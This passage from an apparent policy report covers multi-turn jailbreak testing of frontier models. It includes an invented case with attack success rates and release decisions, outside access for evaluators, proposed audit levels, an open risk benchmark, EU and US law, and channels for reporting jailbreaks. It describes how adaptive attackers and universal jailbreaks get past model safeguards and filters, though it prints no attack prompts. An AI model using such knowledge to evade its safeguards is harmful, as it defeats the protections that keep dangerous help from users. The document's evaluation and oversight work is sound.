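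Biologists then read the six successful replies and apply the Frontier Model Forum's severity criteria, which Ferreira describes. Five replies contain only textbook material. The sixth would save a novice some work, but the attack that produced it fails on every other request. The developer rates it low severity and repairs the weakness. A team of human experts spends 200 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and doesn't find one. In a practice run, the developer takes nine days to notice and repair a planted weakness. Its experts estimate that a novice would need at least three months to complete a project.

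The developer makes a separate decision for each version of the model, as GovAI recommends:

| Version | Main evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Public product with all safeguards | 2% of requests succeeded, upper limit about 4%, no universal jailbreak | Release |
| Version with relaxed filters for biologists | Up to 41% of requests could succeed | Restrict to vetted laboratories and monitor their use |
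| Downloadable weights | 41% of requests succeeded, and users could remove the remaining refusals | Withhold |

In a variant of this case, the only change is that the human experts find a jailbreak in the 150th hour. It works on 240 of the 300 requests with all the safeguards on, and the biologists confirm that the answers would help a novice. The automated result is still 2%, because the attacker models never found this technique. But an attacker would now have to get past the safeguards only once, and the estimate of how many people would give up no longer holds. Under the third rule, the developer delays the public release. If it finds a repair that works and the experts can't get round it, the release can go ahead. If it can't find a repair, it keeps the model from the public.

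A smaller change would also alter the outcome. Suppose the developer learns that a suspended user can open a new account in a few minutes. Twenty conversations are then too few to represent a persistent attacker, so the developer repeats the test with 200 conversations, and 27 requests (9%) succeed. Under the second rule, the developer must limit the product to vetted customers until it has fixed its account checks and the product passes again.

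If a careful study found that novices did no better with the unfiltered model than with a search engine, the 41% would no longer be a reason to withhold the weights. But if further training lowered that figure from 41% to 35%, all three decisions would stay the same, and the improvement would not justify release.

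## Who outside the company can check the results?

In the invented case, the developer released its product after adaptive attackers succeeded on only 2% of 300 dangerous requests, with 20 conversations for each request. Everyone else has to take that figure on trust unless someone outside the company can repeat the test. Real developers do let outsiders test their models, but the developers mostly set the terms. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

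### What a tester needs to repeat a multi-turn test

The tester needs the same product that the public will use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists what a developer can change without changing the underlying model, including its standing instructions, filters, tools, memory, rate limits and monitoring thresholds. A small change to any of these can make earlier test results out of date. In a related problem, a misconfigured version of GPT-5.5 kept AISI from verifying the final safeguards.

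The test also takes a lot of queries. Repeating the invented test could take 60,000 messages, at up to ten turns per conversation. Sending them from an account limited to 20 messages a minute would take 50 hours. A stricter test, with 100 attempts at each request, would take more than ten days running continuously.

Account suspensions are harder to deal with. If the developer suspends the tester after five of the 20 conversations, the tester can't find out how the filters would have handled the other 15. But suspension is also a safeguard, so a tester exempt from it is testing a weaker product. The tester therefore needs exempt accounts to measure the model and its filters, and ordinary accounts to measure how soon the developer suspends a user and how easily a banned user can return. In the invented case, the ordinary accounts would show whether 20 conversations was a realistic limit.

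Outside testers also benefit from knowing which safeguard stopped each attack. A refusal by the model and a block by a filter can look the same to them, but only the refusal would protect a customer with relaxed filters. OpenAI told the private groups that tested Astra which safeguard was responsible. Testers who can switch the filters off can work this out by comparing results with and without filtering.

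Finally, the tester needs time before launch. The EU's code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Astra's delay lasted about 19 business days, from the first warning to public release. An outsider who started on the day of the warning would have had barely enough time for one evaluation, and none to repeat it after a repair.

### What different outsiders can see

| Tester | Usual access | Main weakness |
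|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | The released product | Can't see which safeguard acted, and may lose the account |
| Government institute | Sometimes versions not yet released, the model's written reasoning and internal documents | Needs the developer's agreement, and has trouble hiring enough experts |
| Contracted tester | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the developer for access and sometimes for payment |

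As of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, according to Brundage and colleagues. That is enough to disprove a strong claim. For example, anyone who finds a universal jailbreak while using the public website disproves a developer's claim that its product has none. Confirming a claim this way is much harder, because a low attack success rate could mean that the safeguards are strong or that the tester ran out of queries.

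Public testers have the advantage of attacking the real product. Pre-launch testers have more access, but the developer may change the product after they finish. A sensible check would be to run the same attacks twice, first with inside access and then on the public version. A large difference between the results would suggest that the first result no longer applies.

The categories also overlap. FAR.AI tests models before launch for developers including OpenAI, and after launch for the EU's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models under the EU AI Act.

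### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of this work under public supervision, much as accountants audit companies' finances. They doubt that governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the industry, and they would rather not give any one institution all the power to judge AI companies. The auditors would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because they can learn little from testing a well-protected public product about a version with weaker safeguards that the company supplies to one customer.

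The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can support:

| Level | Length | What the auditor could do about a multi-turn claim | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Attack several versions, with the filters on and off | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Remove every safeguard, repeat some of the developer's own tests, and confirm that the public has the same model | $1 million or more |
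| AAL-3, high | Several years | Examine any system or decision, and monitor changes continuously | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Check the claim even if the company is actively trying to deceive the auditor | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. They thought the top two levels might be possible in 2027 if investment began soon. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

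A multi-turn result that supports a release needs an AAL-2 audit. An AAL-1 auditor could attack the product and find that the 2% figure was badly wrong. But that auditor accepts most of what the company says about its own work, and so might not notice if the company ran the test with five different attackers and published only the lowest rate. AAL-2 is meant to catch such selective reporting. It also lets the auditor check whether the company followed its own release gate.

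At the price Young paid, 60,000 messages would cost only $1,500, so most of the money would go to skilled people and secure access.

Auditors can also depend too heavily on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed after an accounting fraud, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients. They would require someone other than the audited company to pay for an AAL-3 audit. The company could still pay at the two lower levels, which are available soonest, but AAL-2 auditors would need revenue from a wider range of clients.

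Even a good audit soon goes out of date. Under the proposal, each finding would come with conditions and be withdrawn when those conditions no longer hold. For the invented product, the conditions would include the model version, the filter settings and the rules for suspending accounts.

### An open pipeline for EU evidence

Outsiders can gather some evidence without the developer's cooperation. In September, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues released the Systemic Risk Index with public code and data (*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, 2026). The index groups 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks by the four main risks in the EU code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI.

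The pipeline tests each item in its original form, then in several reworded forms, and then inside an invented work situation with its own documents and conversation history. The original form doesn't count towards the score, since a model may have seen it in training. Higher scores are safer:

| Model | Reworded | Invented situation | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0 | 90.7 | 87.9 | 73.1 |
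| Gemma 4 31B | 78.5 | 66.2 | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6 | 72.3 | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 69.0 | 51.5 | 60.3 | 30.8 |

The worst-case score uses only the lowest score for each item. Gemma and Llama have the same average, but Llama's worst-case score is more than 14 points lower. As with success per attempt, the average doesn't show the difference. Across all 18 models, the worst-case score was between 14 and 37 points below the average. The gap also depends on how many variations the pipeline tries.

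Very little of this testing is multi-turn, and none of it is adaptive. In one variation, the pipeline sends a fixed follow-up asking the model to reconsider its answer. In the invented situations, another model writes the earlier conversation in advance, and the target adds only the final reply. These tests can show whether a misleading history weakens a model, as it seems to for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

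A human reviewer judged that 83% of a sample of the variations still tested the original harm, but only 67% did for manipulation. Emmerson and colleagues caution that the index doesn't measure legal compliance. It is useful mainly because anyone can rerun it. A later version could add an adaptive attacker.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, neither the EU nor the two US states with the most relevant laws require multi-turn tests by name:

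| Law | Adversarial testing | Outside testers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Required, but the developer chooses the format | Required by the code, with exceptions | In force; the code is voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | No particular test | The developer reports how far they were involved | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No particular test | The developer reports how far they were involved | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

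Since August 2025, *Article 55* of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document state-of-the-art adversarial testing. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce these duties from August 2026, and developers can comply without following the code. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 law delayed other parts of the Act but left these duties on schedule.

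Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code agree to make their safeguards robust enough to withstand pressure such as jailbreaking, and to test them with state-of-the-art techniques. When testing what a model can do, they must be at least as good at drawing out its abilities as the people likely to misuse it. The chapter uses the term "multi-turn" only to describe harmful manipulation, not in its rules on testing. Even so, a company that ran only single-turn tests would have trouble calling them state of the art, because single-turn scores predicted multi-turn scores so poorly in Cisco's study. That is an interpretation of general wording, and a developer could dispute it.

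Under the code, the AI Office gets much more than the public, which gets a summary only where one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The developer has to send the office a detailed report with all the relevant test results, a description of the access that outside testers had, and at least five random samples from each evaluation. Five samples are too few to check a low success rate. If 2% of a test's conversations ended in a jailbreak, five random ones would include a jailbreak only about 10% of the time. The office can ask for more samples, but the report isn't due until the model goes on the market, and the office can agree to accept it up to 15 business days later, so it may have no chance to check a claim before launch.

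A newer EU rule comes closer to requiring that safeguards hold up in conversation. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that foreseeably produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people without their consent, if they lack adequate safeguards. The introduction to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get round them "without significant technical modification". Multi-turn attacks probably count, because an attacker who only continues a conversation has not modified the system.

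The American laws rely on disclosure. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), whose stated aim is greater transparency, requires large developers to publish their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) will require similar reports. It will also require developers to explain in their published frameworks how they use third parties to assess whether their safeguards work. The New York act sets no minimum amount of outside testing, and developers can redact trade secrets and security details if they describe and justify the redactions.

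New York's law could still make a multi-turn test binding. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own published framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A developer whose framework requires models to pass a multi-turn test before release would have a legal duty to follow that requirement. This also gives developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. A $1 million fine may not worry them much, since it is less than 0.2% of the revenue of any large developer, which the law defines as one with revenue above $500 million.

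### Where can someone report a jailbreak?

People who have no contract with the company also find jailbreaks, and Gleave and Barton-Cooper argue that they often have no safe way to report them. In August 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to do so. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

Google directs users to the feedback tools in its products, where they can flag a harmful response but can't describe the method that produced it. These tools are especially unsuitable for reporting multi-turn attacks, because the last response may reveal little about the conversation that led to it.

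OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks that accept selected researchers and require them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed, and OpenAI's covers all findings and communications. A researcher whose jailbreak also works on a competitor's model may therefore not be free to warn the competitor. Anthropic has a more open channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. It doesn't pay, but anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

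Researchers also face legal risk, since trying to get harmful output usually breaks a company's terms of use. Signatories to the EU code must give a number of independent evaluators free access after release, must not retaliate against them legally or technically, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. But the developer chooses these evaluators from applicants, so someone who finds a jailbreak while using the ordinary product may not be protected. Brundage and colleagues propose wider legal protection for researchers who act in good faith and follow established practices.

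Developers have some good reasons for limiting access and publication. Deep access can expose trade secrets or the model's weights, and publishing a jailbreak before the fix is ready can help attackers. The second reason justifies delaying publication, but not requiring researchers to stay silent after the company has fixed the weakness. Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme because these problems take long-term work across several disciplines. Gleave and Barton-Cooper dispute that fixes take so long, and suspect that companies also fear creating a record that could be used against them in court. That is plausible, but they don't show that any company has ignored a report for this reason.

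Their remedy starts with four steps that companies could take now:

1. Narrow the agreements, so that researchers can publish a general account after a repair or a set period, and can warn governments and other affected companies.
2. Publish the criteria for judging severity, ideally with an independent appeal.
3. Accept reports all year and for every serious type of harm.
4. Share jailbreak data and repairs with other developers.

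Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive reports, grade them, notify every affected company at once, and coordinate publication. It would be modeled on CERT/CC, which has done this for software flaws since 1988. University researchers took a first step in July 2026 with FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process.

A clearinghouse would create risks, because it would hold many working jailbreaks and tell more people about each one. If every organisation that receives a report has an independent 2% chance of leaking it before the repair, telling ten of them raises the risk of a leak from 2% to about 18%. That added risk may be worth taking when a jailbreak works on all ten companies' models, since otherwise nine of them would stay exposed. When it works on only one company's models, the clearinghouse should tell only that company. Gleave and Barton-Cooper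 also want the clearinghouse to publish how long each company takes to repair its models, which would let outsiders check a developer's claim that it can safely fix jailbreaks after launch.
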